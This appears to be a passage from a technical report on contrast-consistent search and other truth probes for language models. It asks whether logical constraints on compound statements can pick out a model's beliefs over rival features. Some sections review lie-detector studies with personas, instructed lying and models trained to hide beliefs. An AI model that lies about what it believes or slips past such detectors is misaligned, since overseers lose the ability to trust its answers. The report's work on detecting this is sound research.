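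van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, found a similar push towards certainty in neural networks trained under logical constraints. In their example, a network looks at a traffic light and estimates the probability that the red light is on and the probability that the green one is. The constraint is that both can't be on. If the network treats the two as independent, the probability of breaking the constraint is $p(\text{red}) \times p(\text{green})$, which is zero only if one of the factors is zero. The network has to declare one of the lights off, even without any evidence about which. It can't express that red and green are equally likely and exclude each other, although credences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the conjunction are perfectly coherent. They prove that the same happens with other constraints: a network that assumes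 independence can fully satisfy a constraint only by being certain about enough statements to guarantee it.

*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes how much the independence assumption matters. It attributes the conclusion to a non-standard version of the training loss that leaves out negative examples, and reports experiments in which assuming independence helped networks learn. That may well be right about training such networks, but it doesn't affect the point about credences, because an assumption that is useful for learning can still be false about the weather.

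### Coherent answers that contain no information

CCS needed the confidence loss to rule out a probe that returns 0.5 for every text. With compounds in the data, coherence alone rules it out. The split rule requires the probe's outputs for two conjunctions to add up to its output for one atomic statement, and $0.5 + 0.5$ is not 0.5, so the split loss is 0.25 for every pair of statements. The constant 0.5 still satisfies the negation, entailment, equivalence and sum rules, as well as the bounds for conjunctions and disjunctions. No constant satisfies both the split rule and the negation rule, because the first holds only for 0 and the second only for 0.5.

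Unfortunately, a slightly more complicated probe satisfies everything while knowing just as little. It returns 0.5 for every atomic statement and its negation, 0.25 for the conjunction of two different atomic statements (negated or not), and 0.75 for their disjunction:

| Rule | Constant 0.5 | Probe that reads only form |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Sum | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.5 |
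| Split | 0.5 + 0.5 ≠ 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |

These are the credences of someone who gives each of the four worlds a probability of 0.25. More generally, the probe returns the fraction of rows in a sentence's truth table where the sentence is true, and these credences are coherent for any number of atomic statements and any combination of connectives. The probe would give "Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy" the same 0.25 as "Paris is in Spain and Rome is in Norway".

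A linear probe could plausibly learn to output 0.25 for conjunctions, 0.5 for atomic statements and 0.75 for disjunctions. It only needs a direction in activation space that separates "and" from "or" and places the three forms at about −1.1, 0 and 1.1 before the sigmoid. Subtracting the mean activation for each sentence form, as CCS does for "Yes" and "No", would remove this constant shift, though form could still affect the activations in other ways.

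Constraints based on meaning would also penalize this probe. If the training data include "the light is red and the light is green", and the researcher penalizes any credence above zero in that sentence, the probe's credence of 0.25 adds to the loss. But a probe could avoid the penalty by spreading its credence evenly over the remaining worlds, giving one third each to red, green and neither. Spreading credence evenly in this way is always coherent, so coherence can't force a probe to favor one remaining world over another.

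### Confidence and conjunction pull in opposite directions

The confidence loss pushes a probe away from credences of 0.5. The form-only probe gives 0.5 to each atomic statement and to its negation, so it incurs a confidence loss of 0.25 per pair. It therefore seems natural to keep this loss and add the new constraints to it.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe the CCS criterion as a mixture of logical consistency, which applies to all-or-nothing beliefs, and probabilistic coherence, which applies to degrees of belief. The mixture is mostly harmless with negation alone. Credences of 0.7 in a statement and 0.3 in its negation round to true and false, which satisfies the truth table for "not", and the same works for any coherent pair except 0.5 and 0.5.

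Rounding credences to true or false can give inconsistent verdicts for a conjunction. Suppose the credence is 0.7 for rain and 0.6 for wind, and the two are independent, so the credence for both is 0.42. Rounding makes "it will rain" and "it will be windy" true but "it will rain and be windy" false, which the truth table for "and" rules out. The same happens without independence if the credence for the conjunction is at least 0.3 and below 0.5.

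The next table gives the losses for four sets of outputs, assuming each negation gets one minus the credence of its statement. The confidence column is the sum of the original confidence losses for the three pairs.

| Rain | Windy | Rain and windy | Confidence loss | Loss from the bounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
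| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coherent credences in the first row have a substantial loss. Rounding each credence separately, as in the second row, gives a higher loss. The last two rows have zero loss, but each puts at least one statement on the wrong side of one half. In the third row, a credence of 0.42 in the conjunction becomes certainty that it is true, and in the fourth, a credence of 0.6 in wind becomes certainty that there won't be any.

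If the negation and confidence losses are both zero, every output is 0 or 1. If both parts of a conjunction get 1, the lower bound forces the conjunction to 1, and if either part gets 0, the upper bound forces it to 0. Any probe with zero total loss therefore reports a truth assignment, in which every atomic statement is true or false and these values determine the value of every compound. Where a model is uncertain, the objective still favors a single complete truth assignment, which may mark as true some statements to which the model gives low credence.

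This problem appears in two philosophical puzzles about when a high credence justifies accepting a statement outright. In the lottery paradox, exactly one of 100 tickets will win. The credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.99, which seems high enough to accept that it will lose. But if we accept this about each ticket and join the accepted statements with "and", we must conclude that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false. In the preface paradox, an author believes each claim in a book and also reasonably believes that the book contains a mistake. If the author has a credence of 0.99 in each of 300 claims and treats the claims as independent, the credence that the book has no mistakes is $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.05.

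Raising the threshold for acceptance delays the problem without removing it. If each claim has a credence of 0.99, it takes 69 independent claims for the credence in their conjunction to fall below one half. Two are enough in the weather example because the credences are lower. A language model presumably has many credences that low, so a probe trained on conjunctions of just two statements would regularly encounter the conflict.

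One possible fix is to drop the confidence loss. In *Calibrated Contrast-Consistent Search*, a Stanford student project, Tao, McCann and Calero Forero call this loss counterproductive for calibration, the match between a classifier's stated probabilities and how often it is right. They found that most outputs were near 0 or 1 with the loss and clustered around 0.5 without it. On film reviews, though, a probe trained without the loss but with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was 87.4% accurate, compared with 86.1% for ordinary CCS. Its average squared distance from the correct label was also lower, at 0.093 compared with 0.107. This is weak evidence, since a probe with random weights scored 77% on the same reviews, and on BoolQ the unsupervised variants were about equally accurate. Schouten and Bloem's probes did much worse without a confidence loss,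 and a probe trained on compounds without one could again read only logical form.

A probe can also be allowed to abstain. *Does It Know?* (2023) introduced Uncertainty-detecting CCS (UCCS), which trains a probe on unlabelled data to classify statements as true, false or uncertain. Using the third class to filter out low-confidence predictions improved accuracy across a range of models and tasks. We should expect some improvement whenever a classifier can skip hard cases, so the gain has to be judged against how many it skips. To test whether the uncertain class tracks gaps in a model's knowledge, the same paper introduced a dataset of true and falsified facts from dated news articles. The dates matter because a model couldn't have learned facts from after its training cutoff.

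A third class helps with short conjunctions. Suppose a statement is classed as true if its credence is at least 0.7, as false if it is at most 0.3, and otherwise as uncertain. Then "it will rain" is true, while "it will be windy" and the conjunction, at 0.42, are both uncertain, which is reasonable. More generally, let $t$ be the threshold for "true" and $1-t$ the threshold for "false". If two statements are classed as true, their conjunction has a credence of at least $2t - 1$. This is above $1 - t$ whenever $t$ is more than two thirds, so the conjunction is then never classed as false. For $n$ statements, $t$ has to be above $n/(n+1)$ to guarantee this, so the lottery paradox returns once the conjunctions are long enough.

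A researcher also couldn't train the three classes with an extended truth table. If the credence in rain is 0.5, then "it will rain" and "it won't rain" are both uncertain. Their conjunction is a contradiction and should be false, while "it will rain and it will rain" should stay uncertain. A truth table would give both conjunctions the same class, because it uses only the classes of the parts, which are all uncertain.

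## Which rival features the added constraints remove

An example about rain and wind is enough to show how much the extra constraints help. The counts and worked examples here are this report's own unless a source is named.

### Counting the labellings

Two atomic statements allow four possible worlds, and we can specify a proposition completely by listing the worlds where it is true. "It will rain" is true in two worlds, "it will rain and be windy" in one, and "it will rain or it won't" in all four. A proposition can be true or false in each world, so there are $2^4 = 16$ propositions, counting equivalent sentences as one. The negation of each is also among the 16, so they form eight pairs.

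Suppose a probe gives equivalent sentences the same output and has zero negation and confidence losses. In each pair it must label one proposition true and the other false, but it can choose either, so 256 labellings are possible. The other rules reduce that number quickly:

| Rules in force | Labellings left |
|---|---|
| Negation | 256 |
| Negation, and "it will rain or it won't" is true | 128 |
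| Negation and entailment | 12 |
| Negation, entailment and conjunction | 4 |

The last four are the truth assignments, one for each world.

Conjunction constraints rule out the probe that gets everything backwards, returning 0 for truths and 1 for falsehoods, which negation alone can't exclude. Suppose it will rain but not be windy. The backwards probe gives 0 to "it will rain" and 1 to "it will rain and be windy", but a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. Conjunctions can therefore, in principle, identify the correct orientation without labels, as Burns and colleagues suggested.

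### Why the simple statements stay free

The added rules cut the number of possible labelings from 256 to 4, but they don't narrow the answers for the two atomic statements. Negation alone allows four combinations of answers about rain and wind, and all four remain under the full set of rules. For each combination, negation allows 64 ways to label the other six pairs, while the full set allows only one, so the answers about rain and wind determine the labels of the compounds.

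This holds for any number of atomic statements that are logically independent, meaning that every combination of true and false is possible. Choose a label $h$ of 0 or 1 for each of them, by tossing a coin if you like, and work out the compounds from the truth tables:

$$h(\neg A) = 1 - h(A), \qquad h(A \land B) = h(A)\,h(B), \qquad h(A \lor B) = \max(h(A), h(B)).$$

Multiplying the labels is valid here because each is either 0 or 1. The result describes one possible world, so it obeys every rule. For example, the split rule becomes $h(A)h(B) + h(A)(1 - h(B)) = h(A)$, which is always true. So the theorem that some zero-loss probe gives any set of answers we choose still holds after every Boolean constraint is added. With 300 independent questions, negation alone allows about $2 \times 10^{90}$ sets of answers, and adding all their compounds doesn't change that number.

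Philosophers have raised this problem for coherence theories of justification, which hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, all such theories face the objection that for any coherent system of beliefs, there could be others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it.

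The added constraints can still rule out some features that a language model already computes, because the values of those features for compound sentences are already fixed. A researcher who makes up a labelling can give "A and B" whatever value the truth table requires. But if a probe detects a sentence's sentiment, or whether it contains some word, its value for "A and B" may well violate the constraints.

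### Relations between atomic statements

Many atomic statements aren't independent, and this reduces the number of possible labelings. Take the five statements that Paris is in France, in Spain, in Italy, in Norway and in Japan. If they were independent, there would be 32 ways to label them true or false. Requiring that a city be in at most one country leaves six, and adding that Paris is in one of these five leaves five.

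For 60 cities with five candidate countries each, the same rule reduces the number of possible labellings from about $2 \times 10^{90}$ to $5^{60}$, or about $9 \times 10^{41}$. But it doesn't favour the right answer for any city. A labelling that puts Paris in Spain satisfies the rule as well as one that puts it in France.

Denser relations rule out more labelings. The 25 statements that pair each of five capital cities with each of their five countries can be labeled true or false in about 34 million ways. Requiring each city to be the capital of exactly one country leaves 3,125, and also requiring each country to have exactly one of the capitals leaves 120. One of these is correct, and the other 119 match some or all of the cities to the wrong countries.

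Someone has to supply such relations, since logic alone doesn't tell us that a city can't be in two countries. One general rule covers thousands of cities, and the researcher doesn't need to know where any of them is. But someone has to catch the exceptions. "Birmingham is in England" and "Birmingham is in the United States" are both true, of different Birminghams. And as the rules become more specific, they turn into labels. For example, a researcher could add "Paris is in France" as a constraint, which would amount to labeling that sentence true.

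### Wording, sentiment and stray words

The simplest rival to truth is whether a sentence contains the word "not", which separates every statement from its negation perfectly. With compounds, this feature agrees surprisingly often with one particular world, the one in which every atomic statement is false:

| Sentence | Contains "not" | True if A and B are both false |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
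| not A | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | 0 | 0 |
| not A and not B | 1 | 1 |
| A or not B | 1 | 1 |
| A and not B | 1 | 0 |

The feature breaks the upper bound only in the last row, where it gives 1 to "A and not B" but 0 to A. A training set whose only conjunctions join two affirmative statements or two negated ones would not rule the feature out, so the set also needs mixed conjunctions.

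Even then, a slightly more complex feature remains. Its value is the number of times "not" appears, minus 0.5, minus another 1 if the sentence is a conjunction, and a positive value counts as true. This reproduces the right-hand column exactly. The feature depends only on the wording, but no Boolean rule can exclude it because it is a truth assignment. A linear probe could plausibly learn it if the activations record the connective and the number of negations. Subtracting a separate mean for each sentence form would remove much of it. So would a relation between atomic statements, because the feature makes them all false, including both "this number is odd" and "this number is even", and every statement that places Paris in one of the five countries.

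Schouten and Bloem found sentiment when they were looking for truth on COPA. Sentiment should do badly on compounds. Suppose a probe for it gives 0.9 to "the food was delicious", 0.2 to "the service was slow", and 0.55, about halfway between, to the two joined by "and". The conjunction then exceeds its less probable part by 0.35, for a loss of 0.12. If sentiment in real activations behaves like this, the constraints on "and" and "or" would both penalize it.

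A probe that reads a random word like "Banana" should do worse still. If every prompt gets its own random word, including the prompts with compounds, the probe gives unrelated answers to A, B and "A and B". The third answer is consistent with the other two only half the time, and each inconsistency adds 1 to the loss. In their discussion of future methods, Farquhar and colleagues also expect that more constraints would avoid the most trivial distractors, such as the random words they used.

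### The opinion of the majority and the opinion of the average

What most people believe is a more serious rival, since a model trained on human writing has good reason to represent it. Suppose three voters each have consistent opinions about A and B:

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | true | true | true |
| Second voter | true | false | false |
| Third voter | false | true | false |
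| Majority | true | true | false |

The majority accepts A, accepts B and rejects "A and B". A probe that reports the majority opinion therefore violates the lower bound for conjunctions by 1, the largest possible amount, even though no individual voter has made a mistake.

Majority verdicts never break the negation rule, provided that every voter has an opinion and there are no ties. They never break the entailment rule either, because every voter who accepts a statement also accepts what follows from it. All eight labellings that the conjunction rule removed in the count above are majority verdicts. Four come from three voters who each have a different world in mind. The other four come from five voters, two of whom agree on everything while the other three each have a different world in mind.

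The conjunction rule would expose majority opinion as inconsistent only on some datasets. If 60% of people accept A, 60% accept B, and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% accept both, so the majority accepts each statement but not their conjunction. If the same 60% accept both, the majority view is consistent. It is also consistent on facts that nearly everyone knows, because nearly everyone accepts the conjunctions too. A researcher would therefore need statements that divide people in different ways.

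The same group's average credences, however, satisfy the sum rule and lie within the bounds. Two of the three voters accept A, two accept B, one accepts both, and all three accept "A or B", so the averages are 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1. A group's average credences satisfy the rules whenever every member's credences do, because each rule requires that one sum of credences equal another, or not exceed it, and averaging preserves both relations.

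The confidence loss penalizes the average by a total of 0.33 over the pairs for A, B and "A and B". But it would penalize a model whose own credences were 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 by the same amount, so it doesn't distinguish one reasoner's uncertainty from disagreement within a crowd.

### Stories and characters

A viewpoint that describes a complete, consistent world satisfies all the Boolean rules. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein give "true at world w" as an example of a property that coherence can't exclude, where w could be exactly like our world except that Paris is in Spain.

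Real fiction leaves some questions open. The Sherlock Holmes stories don't settle whether Holmes had an even number of hairs on his head, so neither that statement nor its denial is true in the stories, and "true in the stories" breaks the negation rule. A feature that tracks a story would have to fill such gaps, perhaps with real-world facts or with credences of one half.

A model that predicts what a flat-earther would say about any statement needs something like the flat-earther's credences, and those can be as coherent as anyone's. Farquhar and colleagues therefore speculate that methods with further consistency requirements could still find the beliefs of a simulated character. Powerful models should be able to simulate other agents, and a representation of an agent's beliefs will naturally have the consistency that these methods require.

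This seems right as far as logic goes, but it doesn't apply to every character. A character who believes contradictory things, or whose opinion on a conjunction depends on who is asking, would incur a loss.

### Is "true and commonly believed" coherent?

*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* claims that the axioms of probability can't isolate truth, and its argument relies mainly on the property of being true and commonly believed. The argument starts from the correct observation that the probability that a sentence has this property, plus the probability that it lacks it (because it is false or not commonly believed), is 1. The same holds for any other property.

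But this isn't the sum that contrast-consistent search checks. Write $f$ for the property, with $f(A) = 1$ if A has it and 0 if not. The observation amounts to

$$f(A) + \left(1 - f(A)\right) = 1,$$

which no property could fail. The negation rule instead applies the same property to two sentences, and requires

$$f(A) + f(\neg A) = 1.$$

A statement and its negation can both lack the property "true and commonly believed". Suppose most people don't know that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January. The claim about January is true but not commonly believed, and its negation is false, so neither has the property. Their values sum to 0, and the consistency loss is 1. Strictly speaking, then, the property is not admissible, even under negation alone.

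Several similar properties fail in the same way. Levinstein and Herrmann list most of these as things that a probe trained with labels might find instead of truth, and Herrmann and Levinstein later gave "true and easily verifiable" as one that coherence fails to exclude:

| Property | Where it fails | Value for the statement | Value for its negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and commonly believed | A little-known truth | 0 | 0 |
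| True and contains no negation | "Paris is in Spain" | 0 | 0 |
| True or believed by most Westerners | A popular misconception | 1 | 1 |
| True and easily verifiable | "There is an even number of stars in the Milky Way" | 0 | 0 |

The last row uses Herrmann and Levinstein's example of a statement whose truth nobody knows. They use it to show that coherence can be checked without labels, which is also why it counts against this rival. The number is either even or not, but nobody can easily verify which, so this rival gives both members of the pair 0 and the loss is 1. A probe that gave each 0.5 would have a loss of only 0.25. Unanswerable questions might therefore be worth including in the training data.

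These failures affect the loss only if the training data contain cases where they occur. If 5% of the pairs concern little-known truths, a probe for "true and commonly believed" has an average loss of 0.05, which is no higher than the loss for a pair with the reasonable outputs 0.9 and 0.2. On a set of textbook facts, its loss would be zero, because the property would coincide with truth.

The claim is correct, even though the example doesn't support it. We can support it with a property that gives each atomic statement the truth value most people believe it has, and derives the truth values of compounds from those. When there is a majority opinion on every atomic statement and these opinions are compatible, the property describes a possible world, and no constraint on compounds distinguishes that world from the real one.

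### Why a constraint might help anyway

A linear probe can find a possible labelling or property only if it corresponds to a direction in the activations, and there may be very few coherent ones that do. Computing whether "A and B" is true helps a model predict what an informed writer says next, but computing whether it would be true if the capitals of Europe were shuffled does not. On this view, the rivals that matter are the few features a model computes, rather than the $2^{300}$ labellings. Most of those features, such as sentiment and wording, don't behave like truth when statements are combined.

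Compounds also make it harder for a probe to memorise an arbitrary labelling. A linear probe has enough weights to do this for 300 statements paired with their negations, but those statements have 179,400 conjunctions of two different statements, if each can be affirmed or denied. A linear probe could still memorise the labelling if the activation for a conjunction encodes which two statements it joins. It could learn a score for each statement, add the two scores and apply a threshold. This works for "and" but not for "exactly one of these is true", because no single threshold on the sum separates one true statement from both zero and two. Adding "exactly one" sentences would therefore be useful.

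If only a few coherent features survive, a researcher could list them and choose between them using a few labelled questions. Three questions can be enough for eight candidates, if each question splits the remaining candidates in half, whereas 300 independent answers require 300 labels. A constraint that reduced thousands of candidate directions to eight would be very valuable, even though it didn't identify the model's beliefs.

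Farquhar and colleagues reject the premise of this reply, since they expect models to represent many viewpoints. The two sides disagree about how many viewpoints a model represents at once, as directions that work for any statement, but neither has counted them. The answer could differ between models and prompts. For example, a celebrity's opinion may be useful to a model only when the prompt mentions the celebrity.

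An added loss may also have little effect on which feature the search finds. Farquhar and colleagues compared the predictions of CCS with those of PCA on paired differences, which has no consistency loss. In every case they examined, the two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. If the negation loss makes so little difference, losses for conjunction and disjunction might also matter less than which features are prominent in the activations. However, PCA already gets most of the benefit of negation from the way the pairs are built, while nothing in its data encodes the relation between "A and B" and A.

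### Whether other viewpoints mislead probes

If coherent viewpoints are the main rival features left, it matters whether probes confuse a character's view with the model's own. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), using 15 personas who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter. They asked three language models 1,486 questions, such as whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year. Each model answered in its own words, once as a helpful assistant and once in character.

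The probes in this study were trained without any coherence loss, and almost all used labels or instructions to behave honestly or dishonestly. The study is therefore evidence about which viewpoints activations contain and how easily a probe picks the wrong one, rather than about constraints. The study counts an answer as a lie if the answer contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and so chooses to treat the default assistant's beliefs as the model's.

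In the first test, each answer came after the instruction that produced it, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the prompt mentioned a flat-earther. In the second, both answers came after the persona's instruction, so only the answers differed. Two more tests distinguished between possible explanations. One described a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but didn't require the reply to agree with her. The other asked for a number in a particular kind of bracket and compared a correct number in the wrong brackets with a wrong number in the right ones.

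The table gives AUROC for five of the ten probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers above true ones.

| How the probe was trained | Own prompt | Persona prompt for both | Nora's belief | Wrong brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
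| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The persona prompt reversed the output of two of these probes, but the other tests only weakly support the explanation that they followed the flat-earther's beliefs. The "Did you lie?" probe almost never scored Nora's answer higher than the correct one. Nine of the ten probes scored above 0.5 on that test. The tenth scored 0, but its developers had deliberately reversed its direction, and it also ranked most answers the wrong way round in the first test.

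von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the probes instead track other things that usually accompany truth, such as following instructions or giving the likelier answer. Under the persona prompt, the false answer does both. This must be part of the explanation, yet it isn't all of it. The probe trained on paired replies did worst of the five in the brackets test and still scored 0.901 with the persona prompt. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on Nora's belief, on the brackets and on a test of likelihood, but scored 0.171 with the persona prompt. Being told about one odd opinion of Nora's is also much weaker than being told to be a flat-earther, so a persona's beliefs could still have some effect that the Nora test missed.

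The last row of the table is encouraging for separating the two viewpoints. The researchers trained the probe in that row on simple facts and their negations, and on questions where the instruction demanded the wrong answer. Its scores in the table are at least 0.900 for all three models with both prompts. So even when a model is told to be a flat-earther, its activations still contain a direction that follows what it would say as an assistant. The probe's lowest scores for individual characters on Llama were for those from fictional worlds, with 0.892 for the wizard and 0.894 for a citizen of the Federation in *Star Trek*.

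That direction was found with labels, though, and with examples designed to separate truth from obedience, and logical constraints would have supplied neither. "The Earth is round and the Sun is a star" has the same logical relation to its parts whether an assistant or a flat-earther evaluates it, so a coherence loss does not favor the assistant's credences over the flat-earther's.

Labels don't solve the problem completely either. The follow-up question comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), which also tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that show up in their written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only told to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

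### What else a belief would need

Since coherence isn't enough, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating a representation as belief-like, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it should be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it should roughly obey the probability axioms, for compound statements and rewordings as well as simple statements.
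- Uniformity: the same way of reading it should work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and people.
- Use: the model should rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when producing its output.

Accuracy fixes the truth values of some atomic statements, which coherence can't do. A few settled facts are enough to exclude the flat-earther, the shuffled capitals and the world in which every atomic statement is false. But accuracy can be tested only where people agree on the answers, and on those questions truth coincides with what textbooks say and what scientists accept. Uniformity would extend the result from settled questions to unsettled ones. It is partly a practical requirement, because a representation that needed a different probe for every subject would be of little use to anyone trying to read it.

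An example in Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper motivates the use requirement. An investor has an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong, so she forecasts the opposite of whatever he predicts. Her forecasts are accurate, but they aren't his beliefs, because he buys stocks according to his own predictions. A probe could similarly extract true answers from information that a language model uses in some other way.

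Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by editing its activations. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and a researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper, this suggests that the representation was guiding its answer. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that such tests are generally hard to interpret, because nobody knows the overall algorithm a language model follows. Someone who wants to deceive you also does better with true beliefs, but will say something different from what they believe.

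The use criterion doesn't always favour the model's own view over a character's. While a model is playing a flat-earther, its answers depend on a representation of what flat-earthers think, and editing that representation should change the answers. The model's own view might have little effect on the output until the role-play ends. To favour that view, we would have to check, over many prompts, which representation guides the model most often. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave open what sort of stability over time a model's beliefs should have, so their criteria don't decide this case.

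### When the model is less coherent than its rivals

Using coherence to select a probe can also favor the wrong one if the model's own credences are incoherent. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to each of two statements but only 0.6 to their conjunction, which should get at least 0.8. A probe that reported these credences faithfully would have a loss of 0.04 for violating the bounds, plus a confidence loss of 0.18 over the three pairs. A probe that reported the opinions of a dogmatic and perfectly consistent character would have no loss, so the search would select it instead.

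Softer penalties shrink the difference but don't change which probe scores better. The outcome depends on whether the rivals are more consistent than the model's own view. A language model simulates a flat-earther's opinions with the same imperfect mechanisms it uses for everything else, so those opinions may be just as inconsistent as its own. But a character with one simple doctrine might well be easier to simulate consistently than an assistant that has to reconcile everything in its training data.

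Herrmann and Levinstein ask only that a representation be coherent enough, but a training loss falls with every further reduction in incoherence, even one that moves the probe away from what the model believes. It may be safer to find candidate directions by other means, check whether each is reasonably coherent on compound statements, and discard those that fail badly. Researchers could then keep a slightly incoherent candidate and choose between it and its more coherent rivals on accuracy, uniformity and use.

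## Methods that have used a constraint beyond negation

Several methods use more logic than negation, but most add only a little. Each also changes something else, such as the training data or what gets trained, so the added constraint may explain little of any improvement over CCS.

### Naming the clusters with a conjunction

CCS sorts statements into two clusters, and in an appendix Burns and colleagues describe how one could use conjunctions to tell, without labels, which cluster contains the truths. Suppose a probe puts "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Norway" in different clusters. If the clusters separate truths from falsehoods, exactly one of the two statements is true. "Paris is in France and Rome is in Norway" must then be false, and the same sentence with "or" must be true. The cluster where the probe puts the conjunction is therefore the one containing falsehoods.

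Swapping the two labels everywhere makes no difference to the negation rule, but it does change "and":

| A | B | A and B | A, swapped | B, swapped | A and B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last three columns are the truth table for "or", so a probe that has everything backwards treats "and" as "or" and "or" as "and". Only the middle two rows, where the statements are in different clusters, expose this error. When both statements are in the same cluster, their conjunction and disjunction belong there too, whichever cluster it is.

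The method requires a model that can evaluate conjunctions, and the direction that separates true simple statements from false ones must also separate true conjunctions from false ones more often than not. If a probe placed each conjunction correctly 60% of the time, and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 mixed pairs would still label the clusters correctly about 98% of the time. But if the errors were systematic because the activations mainly reflected whether at least one part was true, the vote would label the clusters the wrong way round by a large majority.

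The usual preprocessing in CCS subtracts a separate mean for each kind of text. Doing the same for conjunctions that pair one statement from each cluster would remove the signal that shows which cluster is true and which is false, because those conjunctions are all false. The set used to compute the mean has to include conjunctions of statements from the same cluster as well.

Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. This removes a dependence on labels, but it can't make the probe more accurate. Burns and colleagues had already scored the probe in whichever orientation did better, so always choosing the right orientation would only reproduce their results, while choosing the wrong one would turn 71% accuracy on a dataset into 29%. Bashkansky and colleagues also improved CCS on autoregressive models,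 which predict text one token at a time, but they did this by replicating earlier work by Belrose and Mallen. They also added baselines that read a model's answer from an intermediate layer, to find where CCS adds anything.

### Agreement between paraphrases

VINC-S applies the equivalence rule to paraphrases. A team from the AI research group EleutherAI and elsewhere developed it in 2023 as a follow-up to CCS. Its name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision, the four terms of its objective.

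The team started from PCA on paired differences. Let $a$ and $b$ be the positions of the "yes" and "no" texts along some direction. PCA looks for the direction where their difference varies most, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(a - b) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a, b).$$

The last term is largest when $b$ is low wherever $a$ is high. PCA therefore rewards a form of negation consistency even though nobody wrote it into the method. VINC-S gives the two parts separate weights and adds two more terms. Each statement and each negation now comes in several paraphrases, with average positions $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, and the probe is the direction of unit length that maximises

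$$\alpha\left[\mathrm{Var}(\bar a) + \mathrm{Var}(\bar b)\right] - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(\bar a, \bar b) - \beta V + \sigma D.$$

The $\alpha$ term rewards directions along which different statements are far apart, and so serves the same purpose as the confidence loss in CCS. The $\gamma$ term rewards directions along which a statement and its negation have opposite positions.

$V$ is the variance of the scores of a statement's paraphrases, averaged over the statements, plus the same average for the negations. Three paraphrases that score 5, 3 and 1 have a variance of about 2.7, while three that all score 3 have none. Both sets have the same average, so only this term distinguishes them. With two paraphrases, $V$ amounts to the squared difference in the equivalence loss, applied to positions along the direction instead of credences.

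$D$ is proportional to the squared distance between the average positions of the true and false statements. Computing it requires labels, so researchers without them set $\sigma$ to zero. Every term is quadratic in the probe's weights, so finding the weights is an eigenproblem with an exact solution, as in Schouten and Bloem's method.

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the Quirky Models benchmark, which has 12 tasks and language models that have learned to make systematic errors when the prompt mentions "Bob" but to answer truthfully when it mentions "Alice". The probes were trained on easy questions in Alice's contexts, and had to separate true from false answers to harder questions in Bob's. For one of the two styles of prompt, the average AUROC over all layers was:

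| Terms in the objective | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Variance, without negation consistency | 0.648 |
| Supervision only | 0.630 |
| Variance and negation consistency, equally weighted | 0.611 |

The last row is ordinary PCA on paired differences. The 0.037 improvement over PCA came from dropping a logical constraint. The top figure applies to every setting with the variance term and no negation term, so paraphrase invariance made no visible difference among them. At the earliest layer where a probe worked well on Alice's contexts, nearly every setting with the variance term did about equally well.

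EleutherAI's team thought paraphrase invariance might be slightly useful, but called the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful. The test may have been harder than it should have been because the probes used activations at the answer token, which the quirky models' extra training had not covered.

The test also had no baseline without logical constraints. Whatever the weights, the final score took the difference between the two members of each pair and averaged over paraphrases, so every score partly enforced both constraints. The team notes that this scoring had a large effect on performance. Enforcing the constraints again through the objective added little, which fits Fry and colleagues' view that CCS gets most of its benefit from the contrast pairs.

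### More than two answers

A multiple-choice question has several answers, of which exactly one is correct. The credences in the $k$ answers must then sum to one, a rule that says more than negation does once $k$ is above two. Zancaneli, Hernández and Pfeffer, in *Adapting the Contrast-Consistent Search Method to Multiclass Classification*, a Stanford student project, trained a probe with this rule. They ran each question through the language model once with each answer, and minimised

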